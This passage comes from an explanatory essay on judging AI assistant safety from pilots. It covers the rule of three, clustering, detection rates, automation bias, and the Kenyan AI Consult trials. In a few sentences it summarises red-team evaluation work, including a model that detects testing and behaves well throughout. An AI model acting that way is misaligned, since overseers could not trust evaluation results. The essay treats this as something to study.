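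Bad scores are also more informative than good ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Low uptake can be a sign of distrust, which may be justified. Several users at Work and Pensions were reluctant to rely on Copilot for critical tasks because they doubted its accuracy. At Business and Trade, people in legal and policy roles found it less suitable than others did, and one pointed out that every word in legal text has to be right. A manager who sees that one team has stopped using the assistant should ask why.

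Low uptake may have nothing to do with safety. Some staff at Business and Trade avoided Copilot because of its environmental impact, some at Work and Pensions were too busy or forgot about it, and users in the wider trial may have hesitated to build habits around a tool they would soon lose. High uptake isn't clear evidence of safety either, because people may rely heavily on an unreliable assistant. But calculating a harm rate requires usage figures to measure exposure, which at Business and Trade was roughly 72,000 actions.

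In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a more critical briefing, by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies, on claims about AI and productivity in the British public sector. As Parker summarises it, studies measure time or money saved without showing that services get better. In some studies, people estimate the time they saved but cannot report that a task took longer, although people are known to be poor judges of how they spend their time. Researchers rarely follow up pilots, and AI companies influence much of what gets studied.

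The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a single weak estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). One widely repeated figure, a saving of 43 minutes a day for National Health Service staff, came from 86 self-selected case studies, according to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*. The institute wants researchers to report ranges, compare what people say with what observers see, and track error rates, service quality and fair access. It also wants organisations to build such measurement into their use of AI from the start (Digital Watch, *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*).

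These criticisms are about productivity, but they apply even more strongly to safety. Time saved is at least part of productivity, whereas an assistant can save a lot of time while getting people's entitlements wrong. The two departments had already met some of the institute's demands, one by observing people at work and the other by surveying non-users, but neither set out to measure how often users missed Copilot's mistakes.

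Business and Trade could almost have tested whether satisfaction predicts errors. It had diary entries for 1,424 real uses of Copilot, most with a satisfaction rating, and an analyst marking work blind. But the analyst marked the invented tasks, not the work that users had rated. Suppose the analyst had instead marked 100 results that users were satisfied with and 100 that they were not. If 5 of the first group and 40 of the second had contained serious errors, the department could have used falling satisfaction as a warning sign. If the numbers had been 5 and 7, satisfaction would have been almost useless for predicting errors. In both cases, 5 of the 100 results that users were satisfied with would have contained serious errors.

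## How rare a harm can be and still go unseen

Suppose the organisation counts harms among its 1,000 users instead of asking how satisfied they are, and that staff recognise and report every harm, which is a generous assumption. If the count is zero after three months, the assistant may be harmless, or it may cause a harm rare enough that it didn't occur among 1,000 people.

### The chance of at least one case

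If the assistant harms a given user with probability p during the pilot, that user escapes with probability 1 − p. If one user's luck has no bearing on another's, all n users escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one harm in the pilot is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000, a pilot of 1,000 people will produce one case on average, but more than a third of such pilots will produce none (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). If the harm affects 1 user in 10,000, nine in ten pilots of that size will miss it, though a rollout to 500,000 people would harm about 50 of them. An organisation would need about 30,000 pilot users to have a 95% chance of seeing this rarer harm at least once.

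| Harm rate | Chance of at least one case among 100 users | Among 1,000 | Among 10,000 | Among 30,000 | People harmed in a rollout to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 5 |

The same percentages recur because the chance of seeing at least one case depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of cases. That chance is 63% when one case is expected and 95% when three are.

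### The rule of three

After a quiet pilot, the useful calculation runs the other way. The manager knows that nothing happened and wants to know which harm rates are still believable. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any rate so high that fewer than 5% of pilots would have stayed quiet. The highest rate that survives is the upper bound, and it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/n.

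James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this rule of three to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" A group of surgeons in Cologne repeated the advice in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995). They told colleagues to remember 3/n when they read of a complication rate of zero or had not yet had a disaster of their own. They recommended the rule for samples larger than 30. With 10 patients, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

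For the pilot of 1,000 people, the upper bound is 0.3%, or 3 people in 1,000. A rollout to 500,000 people is 500 times as large, so up to 3 × 500 = 1,500 people might come to harm over the same length of time. Making the rollout ten times larger raises that maximum tenfold, even though the pilot is the same.

The 1,500 is an upper bound at 95% confidence, and the true number could be 0 or 40. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 0.3% or higher, at most one pilot in twenty would have had as few harms as this one. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on what the manager had reason to believe beforehand.

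*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism of these bounds compounds when people combine several of them. Suppose the organisation watches for ten different harms and sees none of them. Each has an upper bound of 0.3%, and adding the ten gives 3%, or 15,000 people. But none of the pilot's 1,000 users experienced any of the ten harms, so the upper bound for all ten together is still 0.3%.

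### Self-driving cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic in AI is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for human drivers in the US was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, as the rule of three implies.

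Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer than putting a ceiling on it. It would require about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would have been enough to put a ceiling on the injury rate. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then and had 11 crashes. Researchers could say that the cars might have fewer minor collisions than human drivers, but they couldn't draw firm conclusions about injuries or deaths.

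Ten years later, that distance is within reach. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This estimate compares Waymo's cars with human drivers and does not show that the cars drove without failures. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars keep to city roads mapped in advance. Most of the evidence came from carrying paying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had argued that developers could not collect it by test-driving before release, and they were right about deaths.

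### What counts as one trial

So far, each user has counted as one trial. The pilot also covered 3,000 user-months and, at ten questions per user per working day, 650,000 uses. The rule of three gives upper bounds of 0.3% of users, 0.1% of user-months, and about 1 in 217,000 uses.

All three units give the same ceiling of 1,500 for the rollout if it lasts as long as the pilot and people use the assistant as much, although the last figure sounds far more reassuring than the first. At the pilot's pace, 500,000 people will ask 325 million questions in three months, and 325 million divided by 217,000 is 1,500. A press release citing 650,000 uses without harm therefore reports the same evidence as one citing 1,000 users.

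The units give different ceilings when the rollout differs from the pilot. Over a full year, the ceiling is still 1,500 if each person either has the problem or does not, as when the assistant misreads the names of people from a certain country. It is 6,000 if each person faces the risk anew every month. If the new staff ask twice as many questions and each question carries its own risk, the ceiling doubles. The choice of unit therefore assumes something about how the harm arises, and whoever makes that choice should justify the assumption.

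Uses are also rarely independent, so counting them can overstate how much a pilot has tested. An official who asks the same question every morning for a quarter has tested one answer, not 65. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how much this can matter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts and that four drew a response worse than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. Readers of the card therefore can't work out the share of bad responses, which is the rate that matters to users. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses went wrong.

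### Ten offices are fewer than a thousand people

Colleagues in one office share a manager, a set of templates and a way of asking questions. If the assistant gives one of them a harmful answer about housing, it has probably given others the same answer. Adding another user from that office therefore provides less information than adding one from a new office.

Survey statisticians measure the resemblance by the intra-cluster correlation, written ρ. It is 0 when people in an office are no more alike than strangers and 1 when whatever happens to one happens to all. With m users in each office, the design effect is

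1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent users that would be as informative as the pilot's users. It equals the number of users divided by the design effect. Suppose the pilot took place in 10 offices of 100 users and ρ is 0.05, which looks negligible. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 users provide as much information as about 170 independent ones. With 170 users, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.8%, or nearly 9,000 people in the rollout.

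That last step is rough because, as Kaur warns, the design effect describes how much an average varies and was not made for calculating the chance of seeing no harm at all. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each office has its own harm rate and the rates vary around a mean. Under that model, the upper bound for these ten offices is about 0.85%, or 4,200 people. The upper bounds from the two methods differ by a factor of two, but both are well above 1,500.

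Adding more users from each office hardly helps. With 1,000 users in each of the ten offices, the pilot would have 10,000 participants but an effective sample of only 196. By the same formula, an office can add no more than 1/ρ users to the effective sample, here 20, however many people work there. Spreading the original 1,000 users over 100 offices would give an effective sample of about 690.

A pilot that finds no harms can't be used to estimate the correlation either, because there are no cases to show whether harms cluster. The evaluator has to take ρ from another study or assume a cautious value. Some faults also affect a whole site. If a local administrator can set up the assistant so that it exposes confidential files, the pilot has tested only ten set-ups, and after ten clean trials as many as 26% of offices could still have the fault. All 1,000 users also had the same version of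 the model, so for a fault that affects either everybody or nobody, the pilot is a single trial, and the upper bound after one clean trial is 95%.

### The chance that the next thousand are also safe

After 1,000 people have used the assistant without harm, a manager may care less about confidence levels than about the chance that the next 1,000 will also use it without harm. Estimating that chance requires Bayesian statistics, which starts with how plausible each harm rate seemed before the pilot (the prior) and updates this using the pilot's result.

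The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n and m both at 1,000, the chance of no harm among the next m people is 1,001/2,001, or almost exactly one half. For the next 500,000 people, it is 0.2%. The average of the revised rates is 1 in 1,002, so on this view the manager should expect about 500 people in the rollout to be harmed.

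*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the same even odds for software in aircraft and power stations. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and about which nothing else is known, has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. An engineer who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must first observe it do so for a billion hours.

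A uniform prior is unrealistic because it means the manager expects, before the pilot, that the assistant will harm half of all users. Other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, which cuts the expected number of users harmed in the rollout from 500 to 250. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such disagreements are a good reason to put real information into the prior when there have been no events.

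The same paper warns that caution can backfire when a decision relies on an upper bound. Suppose that without the assistant, officials' own mistakes harm the equivalent of 0.2% of users, or 1,000 cases among 500,000. A careful manager compares this with the assistant's upper bound of 1,500 and rejects the assistant. But if the best estimate for the assistant is 500, the cautious choice is expected to cause twice as much harm. A comparison should use the whole range of plausible rates for both options, rather than the worst case for one and the average for the other.

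### What else could justify confidence

Suppose other public bodies have already given the same assistant to 10,000 people, monitored them just as carefully, and recorded one harm. That suggests a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Adding the pilot's 1,000 users, with no recorded harm, lowers the estimate to 1 in 11,000 and the expected number of harms in the rollout from 50 to 45. The manager now has good reason to be fairly confident, but almost all the evidence comes from the other organisations.

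Engineers have known about this problem since at least 1993, when Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long it would take to test a flight-control program whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Running one copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and running 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. Confidence that the program meets this requirement therefore needs a basis other than testing.

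Littlewood and Strigini also considered other sources of confidence in a system's reliability, such as the maker's record. If a company's last ten products all turned out reliable, and nothing else is known, a uniform prior gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance (92%) of being reliable too. That is weak support for a system that must almost never fail. The calculation also assumes that the eleventh product resembles the other ten, and they knew of no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They thought strong prior beliefs could be valuable, but that people seldom had the evidence to justify them.

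Repairing faults as they turn up also builds confidence in a system, but the gains shrink as testing continues. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total time spent on testing rose almost twelvefold. Testers find and remove the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones, and there can be many of these. In some large systems, about a third of all faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so if the vendor changes the assistant in week ten, the changed version's clean record starts only then.

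An office assistant is faster to test than an autopilot. Butler and Finelli found that years of testing shrink to days if a system receives inputs only occasionally in real use and a tester can run them quickly. An official asks ten questions a day, and a computer can put 30,000 stored questions to the assistant overnight. But somebody then has to decide whether the 30,000 answers are correct. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same shift after twenty years of faster and cheaper computers. Engineers could simulate far more tests, so they had less reason to worry about the number of tests and more reason to worry about whether the tests could be trusted.

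They set no fixed limit on how reliable software can be proved to be, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence an organisation can feasibly collect. They also complained that people quoted them as having set one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful still. He shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one important case, though he doubts that they can in every case.

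In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish confidence that a system has no fault from confidence that its failure rate is below some figure. Suppose good engineering has convinced the manager that there is an 80% chance that the assistant cannot leak one claimant's details to another, and a 20% chance that it does so to 1 user in 1,000. A pilot of 1,000 users with no leaks lowers the probability that the assistant has this fault from 20% to about 8%. If the fault would affect only 1 user in 10,000, the same result lowers that probability only to 18%.

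### How far one clean result can move a belief

Kaur generalises this kind of calculation in the paper that discusses Claude 2. The paper covers red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, but the mathematics also applies to a pilot. Kaur defines an evaluation's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a system is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget.

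The factor is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is uninformative. Suppose "dangerous" means a harm rate of p and "acceptable" means half of that. After n clean trials the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 1,000 users and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, this comes to 0.61. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 38%. The next table shows how the 50% changes for other rates, and how it would have changed after one observed harm instead of none.

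| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no harm among 1,000 users | After one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 38% | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

For a common harm the clean pilot is close to decisive. For a rare one it moves the manager from 50% to 49%.

Kaur turns this into a threshold, the harm rate below which a clean result cannot count as evidence of safety. The threshold depends on how far a clean result must shift the odds to count and how many trials are feasible. If the odds must at least halve and the pilot is limited to 1,000 users, the threshold is about 1 in 720. With 100,000 trials, it is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises evaluators to look for other evidence instead of asking for bigger tests of the same kind.

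The threshold depends on several choices, including what rate of harm counts as acceptable. If "acceptable" means completely harmless rather than half the rate being tested, the threshold for 1,000 users only moves from 1 in 720 to about 1 in 1,440. Comparing a rate with half that rate may make clean results seem weaker than they are, because the two are hard to tell apart. But even when the alternative is no harm at all, a clean pilot would lower the probability of a 1-in-10,000 harm from 50% to no less than 47%.

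One of Kaur's results seems to contradict the earlier argument that a failure counts for more than its absence. At a harm rate of 1%, a 520-prompt test with no harmful outputs provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. The two are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 1 in 750 for that test, and about 1 in 1,440 for a pilot of 1,000. Below the rate at which they are equal, a single failure is stronger evidence. At 1 in 10,000, it provides about 13 times as much evidence as a pilot with no failures.

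If the assistant harmed 1 user in 100, a pilot of 1,000 users should produce ten cases. Seeing only one therefore counts in the assistant's favour, as the first row of the table shows, though less than seeing none would. Kaur treats whether a system can fail in a certain way at all as a separate question, and agrees that one reproduced failure can settle it.

All these figures assume that the trials are approximately independent. Clustering makes a clean result more likely whatever the true rate, so a clean result is weaker evidence and the threshold is higher. Kaur also considers a model that detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout. All its answers then follow from one decision, so thousands of them may provide little more information than a few.

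Testers can learn more by looking for the harm than by waiting for it. Suppose a team of experts would break a dangerous system nine times in ten and an acceptable one only once in ten. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a passive test would need about 4,400 prompts without harm to lower the odds as much at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These success rates are invented, and measuring real ones requires a system already known to be dangerous. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, also count as only one trial. Most pilots, however, are passive, since they count whatever happens to ordinary users doing their work.

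### Does severity matter more than frequency?

Someone might object that the organisation should ask how bad a harm would be and worry less about how often it happens. A public service can tolerate thousands of clumsy letters, but not families losing their homes because an official relied on repealed law.

One way to test this is to compare expected losses, calculated as the number of people exposed times the harm rate times the cost of each case. Suppose a clumsy letter costs £30 to put right and happens to 1 user in 100. Among 500,000 users, that is 5,000 letters and £150,000. Suppose a wrongful eviction costs £50,000, counting the damage to the family, and occurs once per 10,000 users. That is 50 evictions and £2.5 million, almost 17 times as much, so the objection is right about which harm deserves more attention.

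A small pilot that finds no harms does not show that the system is safe. A pilot of 1,000 users is almost certain to reveal clumsy letters but has only a 10% chance of revealing an eviction. When harms become rarer as they become more serious, a small pilot is least likely to find the most serious ones.

Severity does help to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose the assistant saves each user time worth £100 over three months, or £50 million across the rollout. A harm that occurred at the upper bound of 0.3% would outweigh that benefit if each case cost more than about £33,000. If the pilot had produced no reports of clumsy letters, it would have provided enough evidence about them, because even 1,500 would cost only £45,000. It hasn't provided enough evidence about evictions, because 1,500 of those would cost £75 million. A uniform prior gives an estimate of 500 evictions, which would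 cost £25 million, and the rollout would then look worthwhile. So whether to go ahead depends on what the manager can justifiably believe about evictions from evidence outside the pilot.

Kaur requires stronger evidence for more severe harms. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should want a clean result to cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, that takes 915 clean trials, so the pilot of 1,000 would be enough if its users were independent. At 1 in 10,000, it takes about 92,000.

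Expected losses are a poor guide to a disaster that an organisation could not recover from. A breach that exposed every claimant's file might cost £10 billion. If its probability were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be £10 million, which is less than the £50 million benefit, yet many people would refuse to take that risk, without being irrational. Nor could the pilot have supplied the 1 in 1,000 figure, because the whole pilot was only a single trial for a breach of this kind.

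## Harms that occur but are not recognised

The upper bounds above assume that staff recognise and report every harm, but a harm can go unrecorded in two different ways.

Some harms would be obvious to anyone who checked, but nobody checks, or the person who notices tells no one. The repealed housing regulation is an example, since a colleague with the current law open would spot the mistake within a minute. In other cases checking doesn't help, because the harm looks like something that also happens without the AI system. Suppose a patient with a chest infection is still ill a week after seeing a doctor who used an AI tool. Some patients take that long to recover anyway, so nobody can tell from this one case whether the tool's advice was the cause. If the tool is causing harm, the only sign will be a higher rate of such cases than the baseline.

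### Correcting the upper bound

Write s for the detection rate. If the assistant harms a user with probability p, the pilot records a harm to that user with probability p × s. A pilot with no recorded harms therefore puts a ceiling on p × s, and the ceiling on p itself is higher:

upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With 1,000 users and one harm in five noticed, a harm rate of 1.5% remains possible instead of 0.3%.

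| Detection rate | Harm rate still possible after 1,000 users and no recorded harm | People harmed at that rate in a rollout to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 1,500 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 3,000 |
| 20% | 1.5% | 7,500 |
| 6% | 5% | 25,000 |

A pilot of 1,000 people that detects one harm in five sets the same upper limit on the rate of harm as a pilot of 200 that detects every harm. Doubling the detection rate therefore lowers that limit as much as doubling the number of users, and may be cheaper.

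Detection rates can easily be low because detection takes several steps, and harms can be missed at each one. If staff notice half of all harms, connect 80% of those with the assistant and report half of the ones they connect, the detection rate is 20%.

A pilot that records no harms can't measure its own detection rate, because the log would be empty whether nothing happened or nobody looked. Measuring that rate requires a separate check, such as having experts review a random sample of answers, or planting errors to see who catches them. The rate also differs between kinds of harm. Staff may catch nearly every misspelt name but miss every outdated regulation. If nobody ever notices a particular kind of harm, the formula gives no upper limit on how often it occurs.

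### The user as the safety check

Many organisations rely on users to catch the system's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, weakens that safeguard. An official who believes a wrong answer, as some of the Business and Trade diarists may have done, won't correct or report it. Automation bias therefore raises the rate of harm while lowering the rate at which it is detected.

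Training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

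*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to measuring a detection rate. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers classified 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. If officials catch the assistant's errors as rarely as the inexperienced readers did, the detection rate can't be above about one in five, even if they report every error they catch.

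Neither experiment gives a figure that applies to an office assistant. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be (12 of the last 40 mammograms), and the first ten were all correct to build trust. Rarer errors might do less damage, but people might also check less if they seldom find a mistake.

Prompting people to check can help. In a later trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, half saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of that recommendation's accuracy. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, according to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The light would not flag an error that all the models share.

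An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor is supposed to correct and approve. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes this way. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians examined some of their own drafts and rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Of 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose, or diabetes recorded for a patient who didn't have it.

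At that rate, the whole pilot would have produced about 400 dangerous drafts. The hospital had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians left 143 (15%) as the scribe wrote them. If physicians were as likely to leave a dangerous draft unedited as any other, about 60 dangerous drafts went into patients' records unchanged. The number of records with a dangerous error may be lower, because a correct note needs no editing, or higher, because a physician can edit a note and still miss its worst error.

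The most common fault was omission, which occurred in 18% of the drafts. Omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to remember what should be there. The physicians were checking notes of their own visits, so the 5.3% excludes any errors they missed.

A reviewer can compare a note with a recording of the visit without knowing how the model works, and Taylor and colleagues suggest having several reviewers do so. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, which also relied on clinicians auditing themselves, therefore seems too pessimistic in arguing that independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary.

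### Noticing a harm and reporting it

Many countries ask doctors to report suspected side effects of drugs, and researchers have measured how often they do. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these voluntary reports with the side effects found through intensive data collection. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. A pilot that missed 94% of harms would be in the last row of the table, where a harm rate of 5% is still possible.

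Even serious harms often go unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was lower, but still 85%. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is hard to overlook, yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. Somebody must have treated most of those patients without reporting the reaction.

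A pilot's organisers can ask every user directly, so they may do much better than 6%, but even a short form can put people off. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers used a language model for feedback on their plans for 660 patients. In a brief survey after each patient, they reported an error by the model in 0.5% of cases, or about three times. When they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the model's feedback had contained errors. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, suggest that workers may have reported so few errors after each patient because they had to explain each one.

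### Harms that look like ordinary bad outcomes

Suppose 2.0% of patients at a chain of clinics get worse within two weeks of a visit, and an AI tool raises this to 2.5%. In a rollout to 500,000 patients, the tool would harm 2,500 people. In a pilot with 1,000 patients, about 25 would get worse instead of 20. Chance alone typically moves a count of 20 up or down by four or five, so nobody would have reason to suspect the tool, even after carefully examining each of the 25 cases.

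To tell the two rates apart, evaluators need a comparison group and enough people in both groups. The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and count a difference as detected if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

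where p₁ is the baseline rate, p₂ is the rate with the tool, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. For 2.0% and 2.5%, this is 7.85 × 0.043975 / 0.000025, or about 13,800 people in each group. With 1,000 in each group, the power is only about 12%.

Because the formula squares the difference, the required sample grows quickly as the harm gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.25% takes about 52,000 people in each group. Clustering increases the required sample further. If patients of the same doctor resemble each other enough to give a design effect of 1.5, the 13,800 becomes 20,700.

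A harm is easiest to miss when it adds to something that already happens often. Detecting a rise of half a percentage point takes about 2,200 people per group if the bad outcome normally happens to 0.1% of people, but about 101,000 per group if it normally happens to 20%. People would soon notice an assistant that gave claimants somebody else's address, but they might not notice one that made a few more claimants give up on their claims if many give up anyway.

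An organisation that knew its baseline rate exactly would need only about 6,600 people and no comparison group. But last year's rate is rarely the rate this year's patients would have had without the tool, because last year's patients came in a different flu season and saw different staff.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool called AI Consult more thoroughly than most organisations test theirs. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and are not fully qualified doctors. AI Consult sends what the officer has typed to a language model and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

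Penda introduced a first version of the tool in February 2024. Its own quality team then audited 100 randomly chosen cases and rated no responses as unsafe in the 99 that had enough documentation to judge. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of unsafe responses below about 3%. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) write in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the audit helped give Penda's leaders the confidence to pilot the tool more broadly.

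*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of trained physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit that could recognise every harmful response would find none in 99 cases only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two reviews. The tool may have changed between them, or the quality team may have judged more leniently than the panel. The panel also found that 99% of the tool's guidance on managing patients agreed with local guidelines, so an audit that checked only for such agreement would have missed most of the harmful advice. The tool also did some good. In 118 of the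 encounters, a risk in the officer's first notes was gone by the end.

In January 2025 Penda launched a second version, which runs in the background using OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but can then ignore it. Penda gave this version to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool, though the two groups they list add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

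These are reductions in errors visible in written notes. AI Consult also led officers to write more, about 600 characters per note by the end compared with 490 in the other group, and a fuller note may make the same care look better. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

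Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to errors in their care. Patients who received medicines that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they were pleased to get the medicines.

For direct evidence of harm, the study relied on Penda's safety reports, which any member of staff can file. Staff filed 12 in ten weeks, seven from the AI group and five from the other, and the reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of these cases. But the published figures imply that the physician raters saw a meaningful treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, while staff filed only five reports from that group's 18,990 visits. Most of the errors probably hurt nobody. Even so, a reporting system used this rarely can't show that a tool is harmless.

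The reports also show how hard it is to assign blame. In one case from the AI group, a woman in early pregnancy received a medicine she should not have had, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one. The reviewers classed this as harm the tool had failed to prevent, which is probably right. But an officer who expects a warning may check less carefully when none comes, and nobody can tell from a single record whether that happened.

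A randomised trial soon followed at Penda's 16 clinics, between April and July 2025 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). It enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Research assistants, who did not know which officers had the tool, telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, meaning they returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

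Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the raw result because the groups were spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. In absolute terms, the adjusted difference is between 13 fewer and 1 more failure per 1,000 patients.

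The officers' notes improved again. Reviewers were considerably more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

### What "safe" can mean in the Kenyan trial

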